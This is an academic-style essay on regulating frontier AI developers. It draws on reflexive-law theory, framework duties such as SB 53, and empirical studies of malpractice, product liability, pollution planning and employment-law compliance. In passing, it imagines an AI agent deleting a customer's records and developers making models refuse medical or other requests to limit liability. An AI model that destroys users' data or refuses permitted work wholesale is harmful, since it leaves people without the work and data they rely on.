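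If this is right, control has to come from within the field. But companies left to themselves pursue their own aims and neglect the harm they do to others. Teubner proposes that the law shape an organisation's procedures so that the organisation has to take account of that harm, by settling who must take part in a decision, who may object and who has the final word. The law would "regulate regulations" and leave their content to the organisation. Teubner hopes for an "organizational conscience", meaning an internal control structure effective enough to replace outside intervention.

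Teubner's argument is weakest where it infers from complexity that detailed commands will fail. Governments that banned lead from house paint did not need to understand paint companies, because they could name the ingredient and a laboratory could detect it. Detailed commands fail when lawmakers cannot specify what they want or inspectors cannot check for it. This claim is narrower than Teubner's, but it covers frontier AI, because nobody can yet specify which properties make a model safe.

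Teubner calls his theory speculative and says it needs strong empirical testing. He also concedes that the reflexive strategy fails where one side has so much more power or information that new procedures cannot correct the imbalance. He was writing about consumers and manufacturers, and the gap in knowledge between an AI developer and a state attorney general is probably wider.

### The regulatory trilemma

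Three years later, in the essay *After Legal Instrumentalism?*, Teubner sorted the failures of regulation into a "regulatory trilemma". Either the law changes nothing, or it damages the field it regulates, or the field and its politics distort the law. *Trilema regulatório*, an entry in the online criminology encyclopedia Krimpedia, quotes his definitions.

British workplace safety is a case where law had too little effect. A government committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972 that there was too much safety law, and that the amount of it had led people to regard safety as the inspectors' responsibility. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires most employers to write their own safety policy. This requirement is a form of reflexive law, which Teubner described in 1983.

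A legal rule can damage the field it regulates. Suppose machine operators in a factory talk freely about near misses, until a new rule makes every near miss a recordable event and managers start disciplining whoever caused it. The operators respond by reporting less and wording their reports carefully. The factory's records look complete, but its engineers no longer have the conversations from which they used to learn what was about to break.

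The early history of OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, shows how law can be distorted when it borrows its content from the field it is supposed to regulate. In 1971 the agency turned a large body of voluntary industry standards into binding federal rules without examining them one by one, although engineers and trade bodies had written many of them as advice. Inspectors had to enforce a rule about the shape of toilet seats, and the agency revoked hundreds of such provisions in 1978. A related process, legal endogeneity, occurs when courts come to treat organisations' own compliance structures as the definition of compliance.

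A framework duty could fail in any of these ways. A developer could publish its framework and carry on as before. Its researchers could stop writing candid assessments of their models. Or the companies' own wording could become the accepted definition of safe development. Teubner's scheme is a good list of failures to look for in the record, but it cannot predict which, if any, will occur, and regulation sometimes works.

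### Blankenburg's objections and Teubner's reply

Blankenburg wrote his paper to attack Teubner, who had suggested that modern law might be evolving towards reflexive law. Blankenburg argues that reflexive law is nothing new, because sensible legislators entering an unfamiliar field have always laid down procedures and let the substance follow. Even Frederick the Great of Prussia, who wanted a code precise enough to put whole groups of lawyers out of work, ended up with one that left many decisions to guilds and landowners.

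Blankenburg also thinks that Teubner has the direction of change wrong, because procedural rules add to detailed rules rather than replacing them. When a legislature leaves decisions to committees and supervisory agencies, these bodies fill the gaps with rules of their own. Procedures also give people new grounds for going to court, so judges add precedents. Blankenburg concludes that reflexive law is usually the state's first step into an area that it later regulates further.

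The American frontier AI statutes have so far grown more demanding at each step, as Blankenburg would have expected. New York required more detail than California and let a new office add its own rules, and Illinois then added audits. All of these requirements add to existing tort law. This is not a controlled comparison, however, because the three legislatures have different politics.

Blankenburg's other objection concerns power. Teubner's best example of reflexive law was collective bargaining, where the state regulates how unions and employers negotiate but lets them set wages. Blankenburg replies that workers created collective bargaining through strikes and boycotts, often illegal ones, and that laws to restrain it came later. The bargaining had worked because each side could hurt the other. When the British government tried to impose new procedures through the Industrial Relations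 Act of 1971, the unions boycotted them and the government had to give up.

Organisations often set up advisory boards to bring in outside criticism. According to Blankenburg, a board's members and their powers determine whether it changes anything or merely absorbs protest. By this test, the safety advisory group in OpenAI's first framework looked weak on paper, because it was internal and could only make recommendations.

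In his rejoinder, *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, Teubner (1984) denies that by evolution he meant progress, and says he expects the spread of law to continue. He holds that reflexive law is narrower than procedural law in general, because it covers only procedures suited to fields that regulate themselves. His stronger claim is that law is "autopoietic", a term from biology for a system that produces its own components, as a living cell does. He argues that law fits this description because legal decisions rest on rules and the rules rest on earlier decisions. In his view, business and other specialised fields are closed in the same way, so law can only stimulate a company from outside and set off internal processes that lawmakers cannot control. He compares law and the company to black boxes, each of which can learn to anticipate the other from its pattern of responses without seeing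 how it works.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because manufacturers do recall products when courts order them to. It is also hard to test, because obedience and defiance would both count as the company's own internal response. Teubner does not answer the points about unions and advisory boards.

A more modest version of his theory still holds. The same law can have different effects in different organisations, depending on their routines and on who has authority inside them, and nothing in Blankenburg's paper contradicts this. Blankenburg's main points also hold. Procedural law tends to accumulate, and a procedure does not by itself give anyone the power to insist on safety.

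### Three practical versions

Later scholars of regulation turned this idea into advice for governments, and were more specific than Teubner about when it would work. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion and escalate only if a company does not cooperate, moving through warnings and fines to criminal charges and the loss of its licence. They drew this as a pyramid, with most cases settled at the bottom, where companies cooperate because they know the regulator can escalate. The regulator therefore needs a severe sanction that it is willing to use, and enough contact with the company to tell cooperation from evasion. To guard against a regulator growing too friendly with companies, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to sue.

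They also described "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and the state punishes breaches. SB 53 resembles this scheme, except that the regulator does not approve the rules. It also lacks the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid, since its penalties are small and California has no licence to withdraw. When the state's attorney general sought a stronger sanction against OpenAI in November 2026, he had to rely on nuisance and consumer law.

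In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer ask at what point a government should intervene. It can tell a company which equipment to use, limit the harm the company causes, or require the company to plan. Food-safety law often uses the last approach. A meat processor must work out where contamination could enter its line, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules where companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where the government cannot easily measure the result. Frontier AI fits both conditions, the second because no inspector can measure how much a model contributes to a catastrophe that has not happened.

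However, the same difficulty of measurement makes it hard for a government to tell a good plan from a bad one. A meat processor at least shares the public's interest in not poisoning its customers, and laboratories can test the meat. An AI developer's interests overlap with the public's less completely when most of the harm would fall on strangers, as the economic models show. A planning rule then depends on inspectors or auditors who can recognise poor planning, and only Illinois has provided for auditors. (Studies of how planning rules have performed in industry come later.)

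Christine Parker's *The Open Corporation* (2002) examines meta-regulation, in which the state supervises how a company supervises itself. Parker expects self-regulation to take hold where senior managers are committed to it, often because a scandal or an enforcement action has frightened them; where the company employs skilled compliance staff with real authority; and where their work becomes part of ordinary business decisions. The company must also stay open to outsiders, so that customers, neighbours and regulators can challenge its view of its own performance. Parker's conditions are the most useful of the three sets for judging a developer because an investigator could check them, for example by asking whether the head of safety can delay a launch and has ever done so.

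### Framework duties and damages claims

A framework duty is a clear case of reflexive law, because the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and the state then holds it to them. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover outside assessment and incident response, among other topics, and these are exactly the kind of organisational and procedural matters Teubner had in mind.

Juridification can happen through a statute's definitions even when the statute leaves every decision to the company. Here, the definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers developers are directed to write about. Staff who work on a danger outside that definition, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal user, may see it as just as real, but they will find it harder to get it into the framework.

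In a damages claim, by contrast, the court looks back at one injury, decides whether the defendant is responsible and, if so, orders a payment. In Teubner's terms this is mostly formal law, because it sets the limits of the company's freedom without prescribing how the company should organise itself. Negligence also has a substantive side, since the court decides what care required. Teubner suggests that when judges apply an open standard such as good faith, they can stand in for failed self-regulation and replace a trade's bad customs with better ones. Learned Hand did something like this to the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. But Teubner admits that such reasoning easily becomes moralising, and it takes place in the courtroom, leaving the company's own procedures alone.

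A legal claim can still lead a company to examine its own practices. Suppose a developer's AI agent deletes a customer's records and the customer sues. The developer's lawyers have to find out what happened, so they interview the engineers, hire an expert to reconstruct the agent's actions and order staff to preserve the logs. They may discover that a monitoring system raised an alarm but sent it to a mailbox that nobody read. If the head of engineering hears about this, the company may redesign its alarms long before a court rules, and perhaps even if the customer drops the case.

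How much a company learns from a lawsuit depends largely on whether the information uncovered leaves the legal department. Lawyers have good reasons to keep it confidential, and if an insurer pays the settlement, the engineers may never learn why. Two companies could therefore face the same lawsuit, with the same damages at stake, and only one might learn from it.

Blankenburg offers some evidence that the threat of claims affects how organisations run internally. German labour courts were supposed to prevent unjust dismissals, but studies from 1979 and 1982 found that they mostly settled what employers owed workers who had already lost their jobs. Blankenburg reports that the threat of a lawsuit still helped to enforce labour law in the larger firms, and that companies wrote more detailed internal rules to stay out of court. He does not say how far the rules made dismissals fairer, so they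 could have been internalised practice, defensive documentation or a mixture.

### Where the predictions differ

In the economic models, a company's response depends on how much money is at stake. SB 53's maximum penalty is trivial for a large developer, so those models predict little response to the statute itself. The sociological theories allow for a larger response, because a framework duty creates work that the company must assign to staff. Those staff acquire a budget, a place in meetings and a professional interest in the subject. By the same reasoning, a huge potential damages award might change very little if it is nobody's job to adapt daily practice to that risk.

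The two approaches also differ on what the frameworks will look like. The economic models predict fewer and vaguer promises, whereas Blankenburg would expect internal rules to multiply and grow more detailed. Both could be right, because the same document might become longer and more procedural while committing the company to less. Its length would then be weak evidence of safety, and a reader would have to count the commitments that could stop a release.

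The economic account and juridification also differ on candour. In the economic account, a company avoids creating evidence that would hurt it in court but should willingly create evidence that would help it. If juridification is at work, engineers may become guarded about everything, even results that favour the company, because they have learned to treat any written judgement as a legal statement. Interviews with staff could distinguish the two.

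The clearest test of these theories would come if the legal pressure ended, for example if Congress overrode the state statutes. A developer that had only been weighing penalties would then drop the procedures that were not worth the effort or expense. Sociologists would expect many of them to remain, because by then some employees would hold jobs built around them and newer ones would know no other way to launch a model. The remaining procedures would include useless forms as well as useful tests, so an investigator would still have to check whether any of them had ever changed a decision.

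## Studies of what happened when legal duties changed in medicine and industry

Legal pressure on American doctors has eased several times. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) describes insurance crises in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, when many doctors struggled to find or afford malpractice insurance. Medical societies warned that doctors would leave the worst-affected areas, and some state legislatures responded by making claims harder to bring or limiting what patients could win. Other states did not change their laws, so researchers can compare the two groups. They have made similar comparisons for medical devices and factories that release toxic chemicals.

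### How to measure the effect of a law

Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a state caps the damages that patients can win, and over the next few years injuries in its hospitals rise from 20 per thousand patients to 23. Part of that rise may have come from hospitals everywhere recording injuries more carefully. So a researcher looks at states without a cap and finds that injuries there rose from 17 to 18 per thousand over the same period. Injuries rose by 3 per thousand where the law changed and by 1 where it didn't, so the researcher attributes the difference of 2 to the cap.

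The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if no state had passed a cap, though they don't have to start at the same level. Researchers can't check this assumption directly, so the best they can do is show that the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the caps.

A study of millions of patients may still rest on law changes in only five states, and anything else that happened in those states at the time can be mistaken for an effect of the law. Donohue and Ho, in *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, studied caps that states adopted between 1991 and 2004 and found that the usual estimates depended heavily on the choice of statistical model. With a less sensitive method, they found no evidence that caps changed the number of claims against doctors. A cap can still reduce payments, but doctors who face as many lawsuits as before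 may hardly notice it.

### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to reduce their legal risk, with little or no benefit to the patient. Sage and Underhill give the example of a woman whose gynaecologist sends her to a radiologist for a mammogram. The radiologist sends her to a surgeon for a biopsy, and the surgeon sends her back to the gynaecologist. Doctors can also practise defensively by turning away risky patients or avoiding risky operations.

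The classic study, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996), examined all elderly patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people over 65, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. During this period some states adopted reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, such as caps on damages. These reforms cut medical spending on the patients by 5 to 9 per cent, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. According to *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the extra treatment that liability prompted cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

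*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* casts doubt on the savings from capping damages. It examined nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 and found no significant fall in Medicare's hospital spending, but a rise of 4 to 5 per cent in its spending on doctors' services. It re-examined the caps of the 1980s and found no fall there either. One possible explanation is that caps make doctors more willing to accept risky patients and perform risky procedures, the cost of which offsets any savings on needless tests.

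A study of older patients with a broken upper arm, *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?*, fits this explanation. In states with less liability pressure, extra surgery was associated with both more successful treatment and more deaths, which suggests that surgeons there operated on more fragile patients. But no law changed in this study, so other differences between the states could explain the result.

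In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American soldiers on active duty, who cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital but can sue over care in a civilian one. Soldiers' families and retired soldiers can sue in either case. The data cover nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, 2018).

Frakes and Gruber compared the care of active-duty patients in military hospitals, where they could not sue, and civilian hospitals, where they could. To account for other differences between the hospitals, they subtracted the gap in care for patients who could sue in both. They also studied the closure of some military hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. With both methods, they found that patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less inpatient care, measured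 by spending. These patients had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing, and Frakes and Gruber found no sign that they fared worse.

They call this evidence "suggestive", and there are reasons for caution. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. Doctors in a military hospital also treat both patients who can sue and patients who can't. If they treat everyone much the same, out of habit or fairness, the comparison will understate how much liability changes their behaviour. Even when military doctors can't be sued, they still answer to superiors and licensing boards.

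The evidence that liability increases testing is good but not conclusive. The Medicare findings conflict, but the military study has the better comparison. Doctors probably do order more tests when patients can sue, because a test leaves a record that a jury can see.

### Whether liability makes patients safer

The best evidence that liability reduces injuries comes from five states that capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-economic harm between 2003 and 2005. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared these states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that adopted no caps in that period. They measured safety with the Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital billing records to identify avoidable injuries such as accidental punctures. Their early draft found that such injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent after the caps, according to the law professor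 Nora Freeman Engstrom's *Big Data and Deterrence* (Jotwell, 2015). The published article, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), also links caps to higher rates of preventable injury.

The rise was gradual, and the extra mistakes were rarely fatal. Zabinski and Black conceded in the draft that some other change in the five states might have caused the rise. Another possible explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits admit more patients with mild conditions to hospital. After a cap, they may send more of these patients home, leaving hospital patients who are sicker on average and more prone to injury even if the care is as good as before.

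Most other studies have found little or no effect on safety. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies from between 1990 and 2019. Some studies measured several outcomes and so appear in more than one row of the table, which gives their results:

| Outcome | Studies | No evidence that more liability improved it | Limited or some evidence |
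|---|---|---|---|
| Care in childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, including injuries, screening and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some of the positive results are weak. One childbirth study in the review ran 23 statistical tests and found a significant benefit in two. If liability had no effect, about one test in twenty would still look significant by chance, so 23 tests should produce roughly one such result. A draft of Zabinski and Black's paper was the main exception. It showed more non-fatal injuries after caps in 62 of 93 tests outside childbirth, and Mello and colleagues found no obvious flaw in it beyond its focus on a single type of reform.

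Sage and Underhill accept the review's conclusion but argue that its methods may have biased it towards finding no effect. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number or cost of claims or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so places with many lawsuits may have worse care to begin with, which would hide any improvement the lawsuits produce. The review also counts minor reforms that many doctors may never have heard of. Studies of changes in the law are less open to the first criticism, but they made up nine of the 15 studies that found no effect on deaths.

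Differences in what the studies measured explain part of the conflict with Zabinski and Black. A study that counts only deaths will miss a rise in injuries that patients survive, and one that ends a year after a cap takes effect will miss a slow decline in care. But Frakes and Gruber also looked at the Patient Safety Indicators and found no more injuries among patients who could not sue. A slow decline can't explain their result either, because soldiers had been unable to sue for decades. Either military hospitals keep their staff careful by other means, or something besides the caps raised injuries in the five states. On this evidence, liability plausibly has a small effect on non-fatal injuries and is unlikely to have a large effect on deaths.

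Of the 37 studies, only the military one compared liability with no liability. The others compared more liability with less, and most doctors in low-liability states still worry about lawsuits, so the results don't mean that a state could abolish malpractice law without harm.

### Why doctors respond without becoming safer

In the economic models, a company takes more care because it pays for the harm it causes, but doctors rarely pay. Engstrom reports that only about 2 per cent of patients who suffer negligent injuries sue, and that one in six valid claims wins nothing. When a claim succeeds, an insurer usually pays, and the doctor's premium seldom rises afterwards. Patients also bring claims when nobody was negligent. A doctor who sees colleagues sued despite good care, and not sued after bad care, has little reason to think that being careful will prevent lawsuits.

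Many medical errors are also momentary lapses, such as a surgeon's hand slipping, which a larger penalty wouldn't prevent. But doctors do choose whether to order another scan, and the patient or an insurer pays for it. Liability can therefore increase testing without making care much safer. Another study in the review found that emergency doctors' satisfaction scores rose by about 6.5 places on a scale of 100 after a patient sued them. Their patients may have been better off, but a kinder manner can also discourage lawsuits without preventing injuries.

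The standard of care the law sets may matter more than how much a careless doctor has to pay. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied states that changed the standard courts use to judge doctors, for instance by replacing local custom with national practice. They found evidence that care may improve where the standard rises, but no evidence that it got worse where the standard became more lenient or where the state capped damages. Unlike a cap, which only limits what doctors pay for negligence, a higher standard gives them specific changes to make in how they treat patients.

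Mello and colleagues, and Sage and Underhill, would shift more of the liability from individual doctors to hospitals. Hospitals face more lawsuits, often pay for them directly or through premiums that rise with their claims, and can change a faulty procedure for everyone. The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence for it so far. Two studies in the review looked at nursing homes, which are organisations that patients' families sue. One compared nine measures of quality with the homes' own records of claims and found no benefit. The other found a benefit on one measure out of three, a slightly higher share of registered nurses among the staff. (How hospital managers themselves describe the influence of lawsuits is a matter for the interview studies.)

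### Safer products and abandoned markets

A manufacturer that fears lawsuits can redesign a product or stop selling it. Either change reduces its liability, but withdrawing the product also takes it away from people it would have helped.

Medical implants provide the clearest case of suppliers leaving a market because of lawsuits. Vitek, a small American company whose jaw implants had failed in many patients, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it could earn from implant makers, and it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers restricted their sales too. In 1998, Congress shielded suppliers from most such lawsuits.

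Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used this episode to measure the effect of liability on invention by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after the lawsuits began. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patenting of polymers showed no significant change, which suggests that the suppliers kept inventing and sold to other industries. Liability thus harmed innovation mostly in implants, one step down the supply chain from the suppliers that feared being sued.

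*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), a later study of leading medical device companies, found that companies introduced fewer new products in a category of device after patients sued over it. This was true of both the companies sued and others selling the same kind of device. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies did not patent less. They apparently continued their research but became more reluctant to bring the results to market, at least in categories where there had been lawsuits.

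Neither study counted injuries. The missing products might have been dangerous ones, in which case the lawsuits did some good. Companies that held back a product might also have been testing it longer. But the suppliers in the implant case withdrew from a whole line of business, which could not have made any particular implant safer.

Moderate liability also appears to encourage research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers with different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more research and more new products, and very high costs with less of both. At the average level of liability in the sample, research spending relative to sales was about 15 per cent higher than it would have been without liability. The increase was mostly in research on products rather than manufacturing processes, as one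 would expect if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over defective designs. However, the study did not follow companies through a change in the law, and research spending is only an indirect sign of safer design.

Liability might also cause accidents by making medicines and safety equipment more expensive. A 2008 study by Shepherd examined whether accidental deaths, other than road deaths, changed after six kinds of tort reform. Deaths rose after two of the reforms, fell after two and did not change significantly after the other two. Mello and colleagues, who include the study in their review, consider its methods weaker than most, so it provides limited evidence.

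### Laws that require companies to write a plan

The closest tested equivalent of a framework duty is a group of American state laws on toxic chemicals. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen states passed laws requiring factories to plan how to prevent pollution. In Massachusetts, for example, factories that used large amounts of toxic chemicals had to work out where they used them, look for ways to use less and write down the results, but they did not have to carry out the plan.

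*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in states with and without these planning laws. Plants that had to plan were more likely to change their materials or processes to produce less pollution in the first place. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent, but the effect lasted only about six years. The plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them, or planning may have become routine.

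Two other studies support parts of this finding. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used differences between states in the timing and content of their programmes, and found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) looked at individual projects inside factories. A typical project cut releases of the chemical it targeted by 9 to 16 per cent in its first year. Changing the raw materials had a large effect and better inventory control had no detectable effect, though both would look respectable in a written plan.

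All three studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their own emissions. A plant could therefore appear cleaner just by changing how it estimated or reported them. A working-paper version of *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures. But Bennear found that plants also reported more changes to their materials and processes, which makes it less likely that only the reporting changed.

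This evidence is more encouraging for framework duties than the malpractice studies are for damages claims. Pollution seems to have fallen even though the states required no particular technology and mostly did not require plants to follow their plans. One likely reason is that toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, so a manager who had to look for waste would often find savings that the company wanted to know about.

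### Applying the findings to AI developers

AI developers have less reason than factory managers to welcome what planning reveals. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may show that it needs more safeguards or a later release, both of which cost money. Unlike Massachusetts's law on factory plans, SB 53 makes the framework binding, but developers have no measure comparable to pounds of solvent to show whether the framework is working. The pollution laws are therefore good evidence that compulsory planning can change conduct when managers can measure a problem and save money by fixing it, but much weaker evidence about safeguards against catastrophes.

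There are reasons a developer might respond to liability more strongly than the doctors in the malpractice studies did. Lawsuits over AI usually target the company. A large developer has lawyers who read every new statute, whereas many doctors don't know their own state's law. A developer may also have to pay much of a large award itself. And it can change a model for all its users at once, while a hospital has to persuade hundreds of doctors. A finding that caps on damages barely affect doctors is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI would respond just as little to liability.

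Other differences weaken liability. Hospitals treat enough patients to see whether injuries are rising, but AI catastrophes would be too rare for anyone to learn much from them. If five developers each had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, there would be one every 20 years on average. If a new law halved the risk, there would be one every 40 years, and it would take generations to notice the difference. Researchers would have to study precautions instead, and the studies of defensive medicine show that precautions can easily increase without any measurable gain in safety. Harm to individual chatbot users is more frequent, so companies and outside researchers have a better chance of learning whether a safeguard against it works.

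Frakes and Jena's result matters for AI because developers lack an established standard of care. In medicine, a court can ask expert witnesses how competent doctors treat a heart attack, and if the law starts to expect better treatment, doctors can find out what that is. AI developers are still working out how to test for several of the dangers in their own frameworks. Raising damages alone would leave them as unsure as before about what to do, so a specific duty, such as running a certain test before release, would probably change developers' behavior more. Doctors kept up their standards when the law became more lenient, but they had long training, professional ethics and the patient in front of them. A company racing its competitors to release a model might not do the same.

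The implant studies may be a better guide to whether developers will restrict risky uses of their models. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses is in a position somewhat like DuPont's. For example, it may earn very little from customers who use the model for medical advice but face large claims if the advice injures someone. Its cheapest response would be to forbid that use or make the model refuse medical questions, and businesses that depend on the model would lose a product they could not easily replace. There is less reason to expect the developer to withdraw the model entirely. DuPont could drop implant makers because they were a tiny part of its sales, but a general-purpose model is most of a developer's business.

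## Surveys and interviews inside organisations that face lawsuits

The studies of doctors and factories compared a change in the law with a change in results, but provided little direct evidence of what happened in between. Other researchers have looked inside organisations by interviewing the people who handle lawsuits and compliance, or by counting the offices and procedures that employers created after a law passed. Most of them did not measure harm, so their work is better evidence of how legal pressure reaches staff than of whether anyone is safer.

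### How employers' rules became the legal standard

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, developed the theory of legal endogeneity from the history of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned workplace discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. But it did not clearly define discrimination, according to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to Edelman's work from the podcast Talking About Organizations. Employers had to decide what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance.

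Employers left personnel managers and lawyers to work out much of what the vague law required. These professionals recommended visible measures, such as an equal-opportunity office, a written policy and a complaints procedure. Other employers copied the measures, partly because the professionals changed jobs, read the same journals and went to the same conferences. Eventually a large employer without a complaints procedure looked careless. Defence lawyers then cited the procedures in court, and judges, who also had to interpret the law, began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, so the courts were judging employers by a standard that employers had largely written themselves.

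Personnel managers had devised complaints procedures in response to the law, and in 1998 the Supreme Court made the use of such procedures part of a legal defence. In *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, two cases about harassment by supervisors, it ruled that employers could defend themselves by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. Employers cannot use this defence if the harassment resulted in a dismissal, a demotion or a similar action.

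In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman tested the early steps with a survey of 346 organisations across the United States. She modelled when they created equal-opportunity offices and rules, and found that those with close ties to government tended to do so early. She argued that the law was vague, dealt with procedure more than results, and was weakly enforced, so employers were under pressure to look compliant but could choose how. An office suits that purpose because it is visible and managers can go on hiring as before. Her data covered only offices and rules, so they could not show whether hiring had changed.

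Edelman, Krieger and colleagues later studied the last step, in which judges accept the structures, in *When organizations rule* (2011). They analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. A judge might mention a structure such as a grievance procedure, treat it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, or infer from its existence that the employer had not, without asking whether it worked. They counted only the third as deference. Deference became more common over the period, and was most likely when the claimants had little power or when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as a motive.

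Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same collection of opinions and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, so hostility to civil rights claims is unlikely to explain it. The result is less striking than it sounds, because a judge who infers fair treatment from a complaints procedure is already close to ruling for the employer, and some judges may have decided first and cited the procedure afterwards. Parties also settle many disputes without a judicial opinion, and those cases may differ.

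Safety frameworks could follow the same path. SB 53 leaves the quality of safeguards to each developer's safety staff and lawyers, who can read every competitor's framework before they decide. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, courts should not simply adopt the industry practice that results, but judges came to accept complaints procedures even though the Civil Rights Act did not require it. The adequacy of a model's safeguards against biological misuse is at least as hard for a judge to observe as a manager's motive. If the pattern in employment law carries over, judges will defer more often when an injured individual sues than when a state attorney general does.

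### Which structures changed who became a manager

Edelman's account implies that many of these structures had little substance. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (Albiston 2019), an essay on Edelman's last book, summarises Edelman as arguing that they appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it in practice. Testing this requires a measure of results that the employer cannot easily manipulate.

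*Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined whether the share of white women, black women and black men in management changed after workplaces adopted any of seven common diversity programmes. The study combined a survey of when each of 708 private American workplaces had adopted the programmes with those workplaces' reports to the federal government from 1971 to 2002. Employers above a certain size file these reports each year, giving the race and sex of their workforce by type of job.

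The programmes reflected three ideas about why inequality persists. If managers are biased, training can make them aware of their bias, and the company can grade them on diversity in performance reviews. If women and minority workers lack contacts, mentoring and networking schemes can help them make some. If nobody is responsible for reducing inequality, the company can assign that responsibility through an affirmative action plan, a diversity manager or a task force drawn from several departments.

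Training and performance reviews had the least effect on who became a manager, while mentoring and networking had modest effects. Assigning responsibility produced the broadest gains, and the other programmes worked better at companies that assigned it.

Several hundred managers may be asked in a training session to judge people differently, but nobody checks whether they do. A diversity manager has to explain the promotion figures to someone every year. If the figures are bad, the diversity manager has a reason to find out which departments never advertise their vacancies and to keep going back to them until they do. Task force members have the authority to put proposals into practice in their own departments. Making particular people responsible therefore reduces decoupling, the separation between an organisation's formal rules and what its staff do. It would also explain why training worked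 better where somebody was responsible, since that person could follow it up.

Employers chose which programmes to adopt, so those that appointed a diversity manager may already have been more serious about the problem. Comparing each workplace with its own past controls for differences that stay constant, but not for changes such as a new chief executive who cares about diversity and both appoints the manager and promotes more women. Even so, the study is strong evidence that some compliance structures are more effective than others. It suggests that an assessment of a safety framework should ask who has to answer for the result when a model fails a test, and what that person can do about it. The study would be much harder to repeat on AI developers, because they have no equivalent of the annual workforce report.

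### What police departments learn from lawsuits

Deterrence through damages assumes that someone in charge knows about the lawsuits. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used documents and interviews to check this for American police departments in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010). She found that officials rarely had much useful information about suits alleging misconduct by their officers. Some departments deliberately ignored the suits. Others tried to collect the information but failed because of faulty software, staff mistakes or sabotage by employees.

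A city's lawyers can settle an excessive-force case against a police officer without the officer's supervisor ever hearing what the claimant alleged. The city pays for the harm, as the economic models require, but the supervisor, who could prevent the next incident, learns nothing from the case. However, Schwartz found that the few departments with working systems for learning from lawsuits had used them to make misconduct less likely.

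Those departments had to cope with poor data. Schwartz (2012) explains in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* that few incidents lead to a lawsuit, both sides present the facts to suit themselves, and a case may end years after the event. The departments made up for this by gathering information at every stage of a case, comparing it with their other records and having independent auditors look at the results.

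Lawsuits may change how police officers behave even when their department doesn't study the suits. *The Heat is On* matched every civil suit filed against a police department in North Carolina between 2003 and 2011 with records of traffic stops, and found that officers made 16 per cent fewer stops per month after new litigation against their department. But the fall seems to have benefited white drivers, while the rate at which officers stopped black drivers hardly changed. Officers apparently became more cautious in general, without their department working out which stops were the problem. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it responded to a lawsuit by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

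### What hospital risk managers say

Many doctors and patient-safety experts believed that lawsuits kept hospital staff from discussing errors, because a patient's lawyer might hear about them. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) interviewed 35 people, most of them responsible for legal risk or patient safety at hospitals, and surveyed a national association of risk managers, receiving 413 usable replies.

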